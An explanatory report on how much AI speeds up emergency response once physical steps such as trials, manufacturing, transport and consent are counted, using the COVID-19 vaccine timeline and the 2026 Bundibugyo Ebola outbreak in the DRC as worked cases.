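# How far AI advice becomes physical action in emergency preparedness and response

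## The steps between a plan and its execution

Emergency preparedness and response is the work of limiting the harm that epidemics, storms, floods, blackouts and similar events do to people. The usual definitions come from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR). Its *Preparedness* (2017) defines preparedness as the knowledge and capacities that governments, organisations and individuals build up to anticipate, respond to and recover from disasters. Preparedness includes planning, stockpiling, training and exercises. Its *Response* defines response as what people do "directly before, during or immediately after a disaster" to save lives and meet basic needs.

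By late 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) systems can help people prepare for and respond to emergencies by forecasting hazards, proposing vaccine designs and drafting response plans in hours or days. But people still have to move to higher ground after a flood forecast, and they have to make, test and inject a vaccine before it protects anyone. How much sooner help arrives depends on all the steps between the plan and its execution.

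### Ten steps of a response

A response to a new disease has about ten steps. Somebody has to detect that something is wrong, identify the cause, decide what to do, and design a medical countermeasure (a vaccine, drug, diagnostic test or item of protective equipment). Somebody then has to test, authorise, manufacture, transport and deliver it, and people have to accept it. Other emergencies skip some of these steps, such as designing a countermeasure, but the order is much the same.

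Rodriguez-Rincon, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Realising the 100 Days Mission*, group similar functions into detection, development and readiness for deployment, and argue that a weakness in any one of them can slow the whole pathway. They wrote for the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. Lurie and Kelland, who work at CEPI, write in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* that faster vaccine design does not help much if no factory is ready, and that producing doses quickly does not help if trials cannot start.

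Roughly the first four of the ten steps consist mainly of information work, in which a person or a program reads, predicts, drafts or chooses. The last six depend mainly on matter, bodies and permissions, though several steps involve both kinds of work. Permissions are grouped with the physical things because an applicant can draft an application but must rely on someone else to grant the licence.

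Detecting is mainly an information step. Software can scan clinic reports for an odd cluster of fevers, for example, but a nurse has to see the patients and type the reports first. Identifying the cause is also an information step once someone has brought a sample to the laboratory, where a machine reads the virus's genetic sequence and a program compares it with known ones. Deciding is a kind of choosing, but the choice counts only if the person making it has the authority, so a program can recommend closing schools but a minister has to order it. Of the ten steps, designing is the most purely informational. For a vaccine, it largely means picking an antigen, the part of the pathogen that trains the immune system, and writing out its sequence.

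After laboratory and animal testing, a vaccine goes through three phases of human trials, according to the World Health Organization's *How are vaccines developed and produced?* (2025). In Phase 1, researchers give it to a few volunteers, usually healthy young adults, to check its safety and begin assessing dose and immune response. Phase 2 involves several hundred people who resemble the intended users, and tests different formulations and age groups. Phase 3 compares thousands of vaccinated people with a similar group who received something else, to find out whether the vaccine protects against the disease. It must run until enough participants have been exposed to the disease for any difference between the groups to show. A vaccine takes 10 to 15 years to develop on average, and in ordinary times human trials take five to seven of those years, according to *The Development and Manufacture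 of Vaccines to Protect Global Health* (2024) by IFPMA, the drug industry's international federation.

Authorising a product combines information work, in which officials read the trial data, with the act of granting or refusing permission. Emergencies have shorter routes, such as the Emergency Use Listing, through which WHO admits a product for a limited time after weighing its risks against its benefits.

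Manufacturing is almost entirely physical, and its two halves often happen in different places. First, a factory makes the drug substance, the active ingredient in bulk. The second half is fill and finish, which CSL's *What Is Fill-Finish?* describes as filling vials or syringes, then labelling, packaging and inspecting them. IFPMA counts six stages, from checking raw materials to the final release of each lot, and says a vaccine may pass through several sites and up to several hundred quality tests. Quality control can take up to 70% of the manufacturing time.

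Moving means, for example, keeping vials cold from the airport to the village. Most vaccines must be kept at 2 to 8 °C and some at −80 °C, so WHO describes passing them between refrigerated lorries, cold rooms and portable iceboxes. Delivering means a nurse giving the injection. Accepting means a patient agreeing to the injection, or a family leaving home when the evacuation order comes. AI can draft the leaflet, but the patient or family has to consent. This last step also affects the first one. Participants in an exercise that Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues ran in June 2026 argued that countries which expect to be last in line for doses have less reason to report an outbreak quickly.

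### Lead time and the critical path

Lead time is the time between ordering or starting something and having it ready to use. In medical manufacturing it is often much longer than an outsider would guess. The American manufacturer Emergent BioSolutions gives estimates, from its own internal data, in Emergent BioSolutions' *Bridging the Gap* (2026):

| What the manufacturer needs | Lead time |
|---|---|
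| Sterile vials, stoppers and filters | 12–18 months |
| A slot on a filling line | about 12 months ahead |
| Three times as many staff | 8–12 months of hiring |
| Staff with full qualifications | up to 2 years |
| New cold storage, filling lines or high-containment rooms | at least a year |

The company makes products that governments stockpile, and it argues in its paper for more stockpiling, so these figures come from one supplier that stands to benefit and are not an industry average. They also describe routine conditions, and a government with emergency powers and a lot of money may be able to avoid some of the waits.

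Some steps in a plan can run side by side, so the total time can be shorter than the sum of the lead times. *Ten Best Practices*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), defines the critical path as the path of longest duration through the sequence of activities. Each step on this path must wait for the one before, so the path's length sets the shortest possible total time. A step off the path has slack, meaning that it can slip by some amount without delaying the end. Speeding up a step therefore shortens the total by at most the time that step takes up on the critical path. Suppose a trial needs a protocol, which takes two weeks to write, and a batch of doses, which takes six weeks to make, and both can start today. The protocol has four weeks of slack. A program that writes it in an afternoon saves two weeks of labour, but the trial still has to wait six weeks for the doses.

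Manufacturers can save time by overlapping steps. ISPE, a professional society for pharmaceutical engineers, explains that a company can make drug substance "at risk", before the regulator has approved the vaccine, and lose the money it spent if approval never comes. Fill and finish usually waits, because approval can carry conditions that nobody knows in advance.

The best-known target for the medical chain is the 100 Days Mission, the international goal of having tests, treatments and vaccines ready for first authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. *100 Days Mission*, by IPPS, the secretariat that supports the goal, lists all three products, while CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* mentions only vaccines. CEPI counts from the identification of the threat, but the leaders of the G7 countries count from the day WHO declares an international emergency,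 according to the UK government's *100 Days Mission First Implementation Report*. These dates can be far apart. In the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, 138 days passed between the first reports to WHO and the declaration, by Lurie and Kelland's count. In every version, the 100 days end when a vaccine is ready for production at scale, so most of the manufacturing, transport, delivery and acceptance comes after day 100.

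### Why some steps resist hurrying

Money and effort speed up many things. Where they fail, one or more of four reasons usually explains it.

The speed of a biological or physical step depends on the process used. Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, reports in *From coffee pods to moths* that protein-based vaccines can take four to six months to develop because scientists first have to grow a special line of cells. The article also describes a cell-free method from the company LenioBio that could cut this to 20 to 40 days once the genetic instructions exist. A developer can sometimes choose a faster process like this, but only if someone has already built and tested it.

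Equipment, inputs and factory time are scarce. Emergent BioSolutions says that vials and filters often come from a single qualified supplier, and paying more does not produce a second one within a month. The developers' guide *Fill / finish* warns that finding a suitable filling site can delay manufacture, and that finding a free slot there can delay it further.

Someone must consent to a plan or authorise it before it can be carried out. The obvious example is a regulator, but trial volunteers, ethics committees, landowners and customs officers can also delay it. They have good reasons to do so, because automatic permission would protect nobody.

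Goods must travel. Each manufacturing stage may happen in a different country, and samples, bulk ingredients and finished vials all need transport, often cold.

Several of these reasons often apply to the same step, so removing one obstacle may leave others in place. For example, vaccine filling lines are scarce, a regulator has to approve a line's use for the product, and the bulk vaccine has to be transported to it.

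### Before and after

Preparedness gets around long lead times by starting early. An order for vials that takes 18 months to fill is useful if placed two years before an outbreak, but close to useless if placed on the day the outbreak begins. The European Union has started early on influenza vaccine work that would take too long to wait for during a response. Its health agency signed contracts in February 2026 that run for 98 months, just over eight years, according to HaDEA's *New EU4Health contracts signed following pre-commercial procurement scheme* (2026).

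The simplest preparation is a stockpile of finished goods, bought and stored before the emergency. It can be used at once, but it runs out, and planners have to know what to store, which is hard for a disease that does not exist yet. An intermediate option is to store products still in development. HERA, the EU's health emergency authority, plans a reserve of experimental vaccines against filoviruses, the family that includes Ebola, so that trials can start without waiting for doses.

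A vaccine platform, one step further back, is a tested way of making vaccines in which only the pathogen-specific part changes. CEPI's *Vaccine technology* describes a common backbone into which developers insert a new genetic or protein sequence. Factories keep their methods, and regulators already know most of the product. Yearly flu vaccines work this way.

Execution can also depend on surge capacity, meaning production or staffing that can rise quickly above its normal level. Owning the building does not guarantee it. In 2012 the US government contracted three sites to produce, among other things, at least 50 million finished doses within four months of an influenza pandemic. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) reports that by 2018 two of the sites were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7%. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the two sites still in the programme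 struggled to produce reliably at scale. One of them, run by Emergent BioSolutions (the source of the lead times above), stopped for some months after cross-contamination. GAO distinguishes capacity, the buildings and equipment, from capability, the skilled people, materials and quality systems that make them work. The programme had paid mostly for capacity. Officials estimated that keeping one site ready costs $30 million to $60 million a year, while before the pandemic the government had spent about $4 million a year on production orders.

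Many planners' preferred remedy is a warm base, a factory that stays staffed, supplied and in use between emergencies so that it can switch products quickly. In the EU's version, EU FAB, the authorities reserve factory capacity in quiet times and activate it in a crisis (HaDEA, *EU FAB*, 2023). Members have to maintain their facilities, staff and supply chains in the meantime (Agence Europe, *Creation of a European network of vaccine manufacturers*).

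Anticipatory action is aid or protective measures that organisations release when a hazard is forecast but before it strikes, such as cash for families in the path of a flood. It has features of both preparedness and response, but UNDRR's definition of response includes actions taken "directly before" a disaster, which puts it under response. It is limited to measures that organisations can carry out in the time between the forecast and the hazard.

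During an outbreak, AI can read reports or propose an antigen. It can also help people prepare before one. Gavi's *How “vaccine libraries” could arm us against the next pandemic* describes a CEPI project in which researchers use AI to design antigens for a broad range of viruses, so that developers can later use one in a fast vaccine platform. Preparing early gives people years to make and test the designs. It also means paying for things that may never be used, or that better tools may soon improve on, so people disagree about how much to build early.

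### What AI can do now, and what to ask of each case

Vaccine design is a fairly clear example of the current division of labour between AI and people. In Gavi's November 2026 interview *Could AI help us develop vaccines against viruses that don’t yet exist?*, Jonathan Heeney, whose company DIOSynVax designs antigens with AI, said that a human researcher can compare dozens or perhaps hundreds of viral sequences, while AI can search millions of possible combinations. His team might then take the best 10 to 20 antigens, make synthetic genes for them, test each one in the laboratory and carry three to six forward. Computation narrows the millions of combinations to 20 or fewer, but narrowing them further requires cells, reagents and laboratory staff.

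Opinion is less settled on early warning. In the June 2026 exercise, the defence participants gave more weight to AI tools for spotting unusual patterns and predicting how pathogens evolve. Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues report that the health participants were also interested, but were more cautious about whether such tools were mature, affordable and usable in practice, and preferred diagnostics and laboratory links. The exercise recorded what a selected group of officials would pay for and did not measure how well the tools work.

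Evidence on how far AI advice becomes physical action has to come from actual emergencies and trials. For each one, it should show what AI supplied and when, what physical things the response needed, how long each of those took, and how much sooner better AI could have brought the result. The last is the hardest to establish because it concerns something that did not happen. It depends on which steps lay on the critical path and whether AI could have shortened a physical step indirectly, for example by finding an idle filling line or choosing a design that is easier to make.

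## Where the 326 days of the COVID-19 vaccines went

Chinese authorities shared the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. British regulators authorised the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December, 326 days later by the count in CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022). The four older vaccines that CEPI used for comparison had taken five to ten times as long. But about 1.6 million people had died of COVID-19 by 2 December, and the 326 days don't include the weeks in which the virus spread before anyone had sequenced it.

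### The dated intervals

Pfizer and BioNTech finished first, but the American company Moderna, whose vaccine followed 16 days later, gave more dates for its early work. Both vaccines use mRNA, which carries genetic instructions for the spike protein on the virus's surface. The recipient's own cells produce the protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it. The early dates below come from a Moderna announcement (2020), and the trial and authorisation dates come from CEPI's report. Pfizer and BioNTech announced their first efficacy result on 9 November, and Moderna announced its own on 16 November.

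| Interval | Moderna: days | Share of 342 | Pfizer-BioNTech: days | Share of 326 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome published to final design | 2 | 0.6% | – | – |
| Final design to first trial batch | 25 | 7.3% | – | – |
| Testing the batch, until shipment | 17 | 5.0% | – | – |
| Shipment to first Phase 1 dose | 21 | 6.1% | – | – |
| *Genome to first dose (all of the above)* | *65* | *19.0%* | *103* | *31.6%* |
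| First dose to start of Phase 3 | 133 | 38.9% | 95 | 29.1% |
| Start of Phase 3 to first efficacy result | 112 | 32.7% | 105 | 32.2% |
| Efficacy result to first authorisation | 32 | 9.4% | 23 | 7.1% |

Moderna and its partners at the US National Institutes of Health needed only two days to design their vaccine because they could build on years of work by others. Research on two related coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had shown that the spike protein was the right target and how to hold it in the shape it has before it fuses with a cell. Moderna also had animal and toxicology data from earlier vaccines on the same platform. In 2016 the US government had awarded Moderna up to $125 million to develop mRNA vaccines against Zika.

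Moderna spent the next 42 days making and checking one batch. *The Need for Manufacturing Speed*, by Anyadiegwu, Hesselink and Kromann of CEPI, explains that manufacturers usually grow the DNA template for an mRNA vaccine inside bacteria, then use enzymes to copy it into RNA, purify the RNA and wrap it in tiny fat particles. They then have to show that the batch is sterile. The standard test is to keep samples in culture for up to 14 days and see whether anything grows, which probably accounts for much of the 17 days Moderna spent on testing.

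Pfizer and BioNTech gave their first trial dose 38 days after Moderna, but both vaccines entered Phase 3 on the same day, 27 July. Pfizer and BioNTech caught up by testing several candidates at several doses at once and then merging Phase 2 with Phase 3. Much of the acceleration across all the developers came from organisational changes like these. CEPI estimates that a traditional programme contains about 12 months of "white space", such as handovers between departments and waits for committees, and that the COVID-19 developers cut this to less than three weeks. They could do this partly because governments had taken on much of the financial risk.

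### Speeding up one part of a chain

A short formula gives the most that a faster step can contribute. Suppose a chain of steps takes a total time T, and somebody finds a way to do a share f of it s times faster. The rest still takes (1 − f) × T. The faster part used to take f × T and now takes f × T / s. Adding the two gives

new total = T × (1 − f + f/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and apply it to programs in which only some of the work can run in parallel. It holds for steps on the critical path, while speeding up a step that has slack saves less time, or none.

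For vaccine design, f is 2 days out of 326, or 0.6%. Making design instantaneous would have brought the total down to 324 days. (The two days are Moderna's, but nothing suggests that BioNTech's design took so much longer as to change the conclusion.)

Suppose a larger share of the work, one third, could be done ten times faster. The new total would be 326 × (0.667 + 0.033), or about 228 days. Doing the same third infinitely fast would give 217 days, only 11 fewer, so beyond a certain point, speeding up more of the work saves more time than speeding up the same third further. Getting from 326 days to 100 would require speeding up at least 69% of the original time, and 69% would be enough only if that work then took no time at all. Pfizer and BioNTech waited 105 days between the start of Phase 3 and their first efficacy result. With that interval unchanged, speeding up everything else could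 not have brought the total down to 100 days.

The formula also gives a value for work that AI did in 2020. Before statisticians can analyse a trial, staff have to find and correct missing or contradictory entries in the records. CEPI reports that Pfizer used AI to do this continuously and closed its database 22 hours after the last cases went in, against the usual three to six weeks. If Pfizer's staff would otherwise have needed the usual time, the software saved between 20 and 41 days, ten to twenty times as much as instant design would have. That is probably an overestimate, because staff working around the clock in a pandemic would have beaten the usual time even without AI. Still, there was more time to save in data cleaning, which was on the critical path and usually takes weeks, than in design, which took days.

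### Waiting for infections

A Phase 3 vaccine trial has to wait for participants to fall ill, so it ends after a set number of cases rather than on a set date. Moderna's protocol, *A Phase 3, Randomized, Stratified, Observer-Blind, Placebo-Controlled Study to Evaluate the Efficacy* (2020), set the number at 151. With that many cases, if the vaccine prevented 60% of illness, the trial would have a 90% chance of showing that it prevented more than 30%. The company planned two earlier looks at the data, after about 53 and 106 cases.

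The expected wait can be calculated from the protocol's other figures. Moderna planned for 30,000 participants, half of them on a placebo, and expected to exclude 15% from the main analysis, leaving about 12,750 in each group. It assumed that 0.75% of the placebo group and 0.30% of the vaccinated group would fall ill within six months. That comes to 96 cases in the placebo group and 38 in the vaccinated group, or about 22 a month in total.

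However, cases counted only from two weeks after the second dose, which participants got four weeks after the first, so any cases in a participant's first six weeks (1.4 months) were excluded. With enrolment spread evenly over three months, the average participant joined after 1.5 months, and their cases began to count after 2.9 months.

| Cases needed | Months to collect them at 22 a month | Plus 2.9 months' delay | Protocol's estimate |
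|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 2.4 | 5.3 | about 5 months |
| 106 | 4.8 | 7.7 | about 8 months |
| 151 | 6.8 | 9.7 | about 10 months |

In fact, Moderna had its first result after 3.7 months. It was based on 95 cases, 90 of them in the placebo group, according to Clinical Trials Arena, a trade publication. Under the planning assumptions, there would have been about 20 cases by then. The virus was spreading much faster in the United States that autumn than the company had assumed. The vaccine was also far more than 60% effective, so the trial needed fewer cases to give a clear result.

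AstraZeneca began its combined Phase 2 and 3 trial in Britain on 28 May, two months before Pfizer and Moderna began their late-stage trials, but infections in the northern hemisphere were falling. The company added sites in Brazil and South Africa, where forecasts showed infections rising. British regulators authorised its vaccine on 30 December. AstraZeneca took 216 days from the start of its late-stage trial to authorisation, while Pfizer took 128. A safety pause in September also delayed AstraZeneca, so infection rates don't explain the whole difference.

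Developers can shorten the wait by recruiting more people or by recruiting them where the disease is about to spread. If Moderna could have enrolled twice as many people in the same three months, doubling its trial to 60,000 would have halved its figure in the middle column of the table but not changed the 2.9 months. Software can forecast outbreaks, and the AstraZeneca case suggests that forecasting matters. But CEPI estimates that better choice of sites and faster enrolment would take only about one week off the 16 that the efficacy trials took on average. A forecast also doesn't change how many people are ill, and a trial has far fewer infections to count in a far smaller outbreak, such as the 2026 one caused by Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola.

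Regulators also wanted time to look for side effects. The US Food and Drug Administration asked developers to follow at least half of their participants for two months after the last dose. For a vaccine given in two doses four weeks apart, this takes about 88 days from the median participant's first injection, no matter how quickly participants become infected.

### Immune markers and deliberate infection

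If a blood test could show that a vaccine protects, researchers would not need to wait for people to fall ill. The test would measure an immune marker, such as the level of antibodies that stop the virus from entering cells. Regulators already rely on such markers when manufacturers update the yearly flu vaccine for new strains.

Several countries took a version of this shortcut in 2020. Chinese authorities authorised Sinopharm's vaccine for emergency use on 22 July, day 193, and Russia authorised Sputnik V on 11 August, day 213. Both had data on safety and immune response but no efficacy result, and both required Phase 3 trials afterwards. CEPI says the early approvals caused no evident harm, although no regulator it classes as stringent did the same. The two vaccines reached some of the public 113 to 133 days before Pfizer's did. Their developers had worked no faster in the laboratory.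 The authorities gained the time by acting on weaker evidence, which could have gone badly if either vaccine had not worked.

Before a marker can replace a trial, researchers have to show that it predicts protection. For COVID-19, they did this using the trials that the marker would have replaced, by comparing the antibodies of vaccinated people who caught the disease with those of vaccinated people who did not. One such analysis of Moderna's trial, *Stochastic Interventional Vaccine Efficacy and Principal Surrogate Analyses of Antibody Markers*, notes that regulators typically need evidence from several kinds of analysis before they can use a marker for decisions. A new virus has no earlier trials, so researchers have to extrapolate from a related virus. That may work within a virus family, but even variants of the same coronavirus differed in how well they escaped immunity. In 2022 CEPI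 thought that gaps in knowledge of immunology were a bigger obstacle to predicting markers with AI than a shortage of computing.

Even a marker that perfectly predicted protection would take time to appear. A full immune response takes 14 to 21 days to develop, and Moderna measured its volunteers' antibodies four weeks after the second dose, eight weeks after the first. Replacing Pfizer's 105-day wait with an eight-week one would have cut the 326 days to about 277.

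The other way to avoid the wait is a challenge trial, in which researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them. Such a trial needs very few people because infections are much more frequent. Fewer than one in a hundred of Moderna's placebo group were expected to fall ill within six months, while about half of the unvaccinated volunteers in Britain's COVID-19 challenge study caught the virus within days. But that study infected its first volunteers only in March 2021, three months after the first vaccine was in use, because the team had to manufacture a clean dose of virus, get ethical approval and find a suitable quarantine ward. CEPI thinks that challenge trials will save meaningful time only if these preparations become much quicker. It also points out that there may be no treatment for a volunteer who becomes seriously ill with a poorly understood disease. And a trial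 in a few dozen healthy young adults cannot show how well a vaccine works in older people or whether it has a rare side effect.

### From the first authorisation to billions of doses

Britain authorised a vaccine on 2 December 2020, when almost nobody in the world had received one outside a trial. Health workers had given about 1 billion injections by late April 2021, 3 billion by the end of June and 5 billion by late August, according to the news agency AFP, and roughly 9 billion by the end of the year. The first billion took some 143 days from authorisation, nearly half as long as the whole development. From mid-2021, health workers gave about a billion a month.

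The vaccines would have taken longer if manufacturers had waited for trial results before preparing to produce them. AstraZeneca signed its first agreements to transfer its process to other producers in April 2020, when its vaccine had just entered human trials, and commercial production began in early summer. Moderna announced in April that it would hire up to 150 people and go from two shifts a day, five days a week, to three shifts a day, seven days a week, which roughly doubles the hours a plant can run.

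An mRNA vaccine needs little active ingredient. At 100 micrograms a dose, the amount in Moderna's protocol, a billion doses contain 100 kilograms of mRNA. The other materials are harder to supply. The fat particles in Moderna's vaccine consist of four lipids, one of which is the company's own, and a billion doses need about two tonnes of them. Few companies had made such lipids to pharmaceutical standard, or in nearly that quantity. At ten doses to a vial, a billion doses also need 100 million vials and as many stoppers. Many plants now mix and store vaccine in sterile, single-use plastic bags, which saves cleaning steel tanks, but these plants cannot make vaccine when they run out of bags.

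*Assessing Global Vaccine Manufacturing Capacity*, a summary of 17 studies and five interviews by the Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank, reports that shortages of such inputs often limited world supply during the pandemic. One interviewee spoke of 200 to 300 components that are hard to track, and CGD found that most assessments of global capacity do not track them systematically. AI could plausibly help fill this information gap, for instance by spotting that several vaccines depend on one maker of filters, but it would first need data that manufacturers treat as confidential. CGD proposes a neutral body that would collect the data and publish only totals.

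Fill and finish often determined how fast doses left the factory. Companies eased the pressure by sharing manufacturing capacity. Sanofi, whose own COVID-19 vaccine was late, agreed to help produce those of Pfizer-BioNTech and Johnson & Johnson. This depends on technology transfer, in which one company teaches another to make its product. The receiving factory needs the written process, the right equipment, trained staff and working quality tests, and then has to convince a regulator that its vaccine is the same as the original.

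Novavax shows how much time can be lost at this point. Its protein-based vaccine entered human trials in May 2020 and Phase 3 in September, one and two months after Pfizer's. But no country authorised it until Indonesia did in November 2021, and CEPI counts 706 days from the publication of the virus's genome to WHO's Emergency Use Listing in December. For much of 2021 the company struggled to show regulators that its factories could make the vaccine consistently, so a faster design would not have helped.

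Doses also had to cross borders. India stopped exporting vaccine in 2021 when its own epidemic worsened, regardless of its manufacturers' contracts, and CGD concludes that countries with factories or key suppliers had leverage that money could not fully replace. COVAX, the international scheme to supply poorer countries, had too little money at the start to secure early doses, and export bans and production problems delayed it further. By the time of CEPI's 2022 report, it had delivered more than 1.84 billion doses to 146 countries.

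Emergent BioSolutions, a manufacturer arguing its own case, says that even a company with a licensed product and an experienced workforce typically needs years to triple its output. It bases this on its experience with products such as antitoxins made from horse plasma. The claim does not always hold, since production of COVID-19 vaccines went from nothing to a billion doses within about a year of the first large contracts. But that effort had extraordinary sums of public money and many of the world's vaccine companies working on one disease. The company also notes that a new supplier or filling site requires a new regulatory review, just when a crisis makes such changes likely, and this applies to any vaccine.

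### How the 100 Days Mission would save the rest

CEPI developed its plan with the consultancy McKinsey, using interviews with 46 people and a comparison of ten COVID-19 vaccines. It first estimated that a programme combining the developers' best practices at each stage would take 250 to 300 days. It then described a different kind of programme to reach 100 days.

| Stage | COVID-19 developers | Best practice combined | 100-day plan |
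|---|---|---|---|
| Design, laboratory tests, first batches | 9–14 weeks | 5–7 weeks | about 5 weeks |
| Early human trials | 13–19 weeks | 13–15 weeks | one trial of about 8 weeks |
| Efficacy trial | about 16 weeks | about 15 weeks | (continues after authorisation) |
| Filing and review | about 5 weeks | about 3 weeks | about 1 week |
| Total | 47 weeks at the fastest | 36–43 weeks | 14 weeks |

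The middle column comes closest to estimating how much time better information and organisation could have saved in 2020 under the rules that regulators applied. It gives a range of 26 to 76 days, though some of that saving depends on physical changes, such as faster production of trial batches. CEPI made the estimate in 2022, and today's AI might increase the saving by drafting documents or checking data faster. But the two human-trial stages make up about 28 of the 36 weeks, and their pace depends largely on people's immune systems and the spread of the virus.

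Cutting the timeline from 36 weeks to 14 saves 22 weeks, 20 of them in the trials. Before any outbreak, developers would build a library of prototype vaccines for the most dangerous of the fewer than 30 virus families known to cause human disease, and test them for safety and dose. When a new virus appeared, they would swap in its antigen and go straight to a rapidly growing trial. CEPI thinks the swap could take two days if a close prototype exists. Regulators would then authorise the vaccine for the people at highest risk, based on immune response data. Proof that it prevents disease would come later, from continued trials and from monitoring people who had received it.

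Comparing 326 days with 100 is therefore a little misleading, because trials had shown the efficacy of Pfizer's vaccine by day 326, and a 100-day vaccine would not yet have that evidence. The 193 days Sinopharm took to get a first authorisation, based on immune data, are a fairer baseline. CEPI would want such early use only in grave situations and with safeguards agreed beforehand, and it gives a realistic range of 100 to more than 300 days, depending on the pathogen. Its schedule is also tight at the start, allowing about 30 days for design and first batches, although CEPI itself estimates that making trial batches on a familiar platform takes five to seven weeks.

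Shortening that stage depends mostly on chemistry and equipment. Anyadiegwu and colleagues describe CEPI-funded projects to replace bacteria-grown DNA with synthetic DNA, and to replace 14-day cultures with rapid tests that detect the chemical that supplies microbes with energy. A project at BiologIC Technologies uses AI to help run an automated production line. CEPI also hopes for portable mRNA printers that could each make over 100,000 doses in a few weeks. These would suit a regional outbreak, but making a billion doses in the same time would take about 10,000 printers.

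Publications on the mission give very different dollar figures because they measure different things. The US$28 trillion in CEPI's 2022 report is a forecast of the world's total economic loss from the pandemic between 2020 and 2025. No vaccine could have prevented all of that loss, so the figure is not an estimate of savings. Anyadiegwu and colleagues cite a modelling study by Barnsley and others, which found that a COVID-19 vaccine within 100 days could have saved more than eight million lives. The study also gives a figure of about $14 trillion, which is the value economists assign to the years of life saved, so it can't be subtracted from the $28 trillion of lost output. With more investment in factories and health systems as well, the model estimates that about 11 million lives could have been saved.

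### What has become of the capacity

Much of the capacity that manufacturers built for COVID-19 lost its customers when demand fell. Moderna agreed with Kenya in 2022 to build a plant for up to 500 million doses a year, but paused the project in 2024 because it lacked orders from Africa. CGD reports that Africa now has comparatively strong fill-and-finish capacity but makes little bulk vaccine. Restarting an idle plant is hard because its owner has to requalify the equipment, find staff and suppliers, and go through regulatory review again. A manufacturer could instead run a plant below full capacity and keep the rest in reserve, but CGD found no mechanism that pays anyone to do this. *Preparing for the 100 days mission* (Bennett and Embry, 2025) recommends a network of warm-base factories that hold regular drills to practise their emergency role.

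The United States, which had paid for much of the mRNA effort, has withdrawn from part of it. In May 2025 its Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) cancelled an award to Moderna for late-stage development of vaccines against pandemic influenza, including the bird flu strain H5N1, along with the government's right to buy doses. In August it announced that it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, saying that such vaccines do not protect well against upper respiratory infections. The COVID-19 trials measured illness rather than infection, and in Moderna's trial the vaccine had an efficacy of 93% against symptomatic disease over about five months.

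HHS put money into whole-virus vaccines instead, an older method in which manufacturers grow the virus and kill it. The record of 2020 gives this choice some support, since Sinopharm used the method and began Phase 3 on 15 July, 12 days before Pfizer and Moderna. But manufacturers have to grow large amounts of the dangerous virus, which requires high-containment plants that few countries have. A government that drops mRNA mainly loses a second way to make vaccines, one that needs no live virus and can use the same equipment for the next disease. CEPI took over part of the work in December 2025, when it agreed to pay up to about $54 million towards Phase 3 of Moderna's H5 vaccine.

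The world is better prepared for H5N1 than it was for a coronavirus in 2020, because flu vaccine factories run every year and could switch strains. A World Health Organization survey of manufacturers, based on 2019 capacity, estimated that they could make 8.3 billion doses of pandemic vaccine in twelve months at best, and about half that on more cautious assumptions. People would probably need two doses each. The US government ordered enough finished H5 vaccine to bring its stock to more than 10 million doses by early 2025, which would cover about 1.5% of its population at two doses each. Everyone else would have to wait for the factories, and the survey estimated that the first supplies would arrive four to six months after the start of a pandemic.

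## AI warnings and containment in the 2026 Ebola outbreak

In 2026, an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) became the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record. No licensed vaccine or treatment existed for the virus, so responders had to use older methods: finding and isolating sick people, tracing everyone they might have infected, and burying the dead safely. AI tools supplied warnings and analyses from the day the DRC declared the outbreak.

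### From the first deaths to 12,550 cases

The virus had probably been spreading for about three months before anyone identified it. *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Mooring, Koval and colleagues, 2026) used simulations at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to estimate that the first person caught it from an animal in mid to late February. The earliest known patient, a health worker, fell ill on 24 April and died in Bunia, the capital of Ituri province.

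On 5 May WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in the same province, where four health workers had died within four days. A response team investigated on 13 May, and two days later the national laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed Bundibugyo virus. By then there were 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths, according to WHO's first outbreak report (2026). WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May.

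The counts below cover only laboratory-confirmed cases in the DRC. The May figures come from WHO Africa's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026), the July figures from *Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak and Cross-Border Response*, and the August figures from Kabasele, Meyer and colleagues' *Characteristics and Monitoring of the 2026 Outbreak of Ebola Disease* (2026). The September figures come from *National Ebola preparedness policy architecture and health system readiness*, and the latest from WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

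| Date | Confirmed cases | Confirmed deaths | New cases per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | 105 | 10 | – |
| 1 July | 1,460 | 452 | 36 |
| 21 August | 5,458 | 2,606 | 78 |
| 23 September | 7,890 | 3,799 | 74 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 | 67 |

According to these figures, the outbreak stopped accelerating during the summer and has since added roughly 70 cases a day. Part of the levelling off may not be real, because laboratories can confirm only the cases they test. In November, *Persistent gaps between resources and action remain six months on*, by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), still described the outbreak as out of control. WHO counted active transmission in 44 of the 69 affected health zones in early December.

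### The test that missed the virus

Laboratory staff had samples before WHO received its alert. Jean-Jacques Muyembe, who heads the DRC's national biomedical research institute, says in WNYC's *Ebola testing has improved in DRC but still isn't nearly enough* that the first tests took place on 30 April. The laboratory in Bunia used GeneXpert, a machine that detects viral genes automatically once someone has loaded a cartridge. The samples tested negative, as did more samples about two weeks later. The cartridge detects only the Zaire species of Ebola, which had caused most of the country's earlier outbreaks.

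Muyembe said in a MyJoyOnline article that after the negative results, the Bunia laboratory set the samples aside instead of sending them on. It had no sequencing equipment, and only laboratories in Kinshasa and rebel-held Goma could identify other species. Blood from 13 patients eventually reached Kinshasa, where the institute tested it on 14 May and had eight positive results the next day.

A cartridge that recognised the virus could therefore have brought confirmation forward by up to 15 days. Sending the first samples straight to Kinshasa, 2,000 kilometres away, would have saved somewhat less time. A program that compared negative results with reports of dying health workers might have prompted staff to send samples there in early May, but a written laboratory rule might have done the same.

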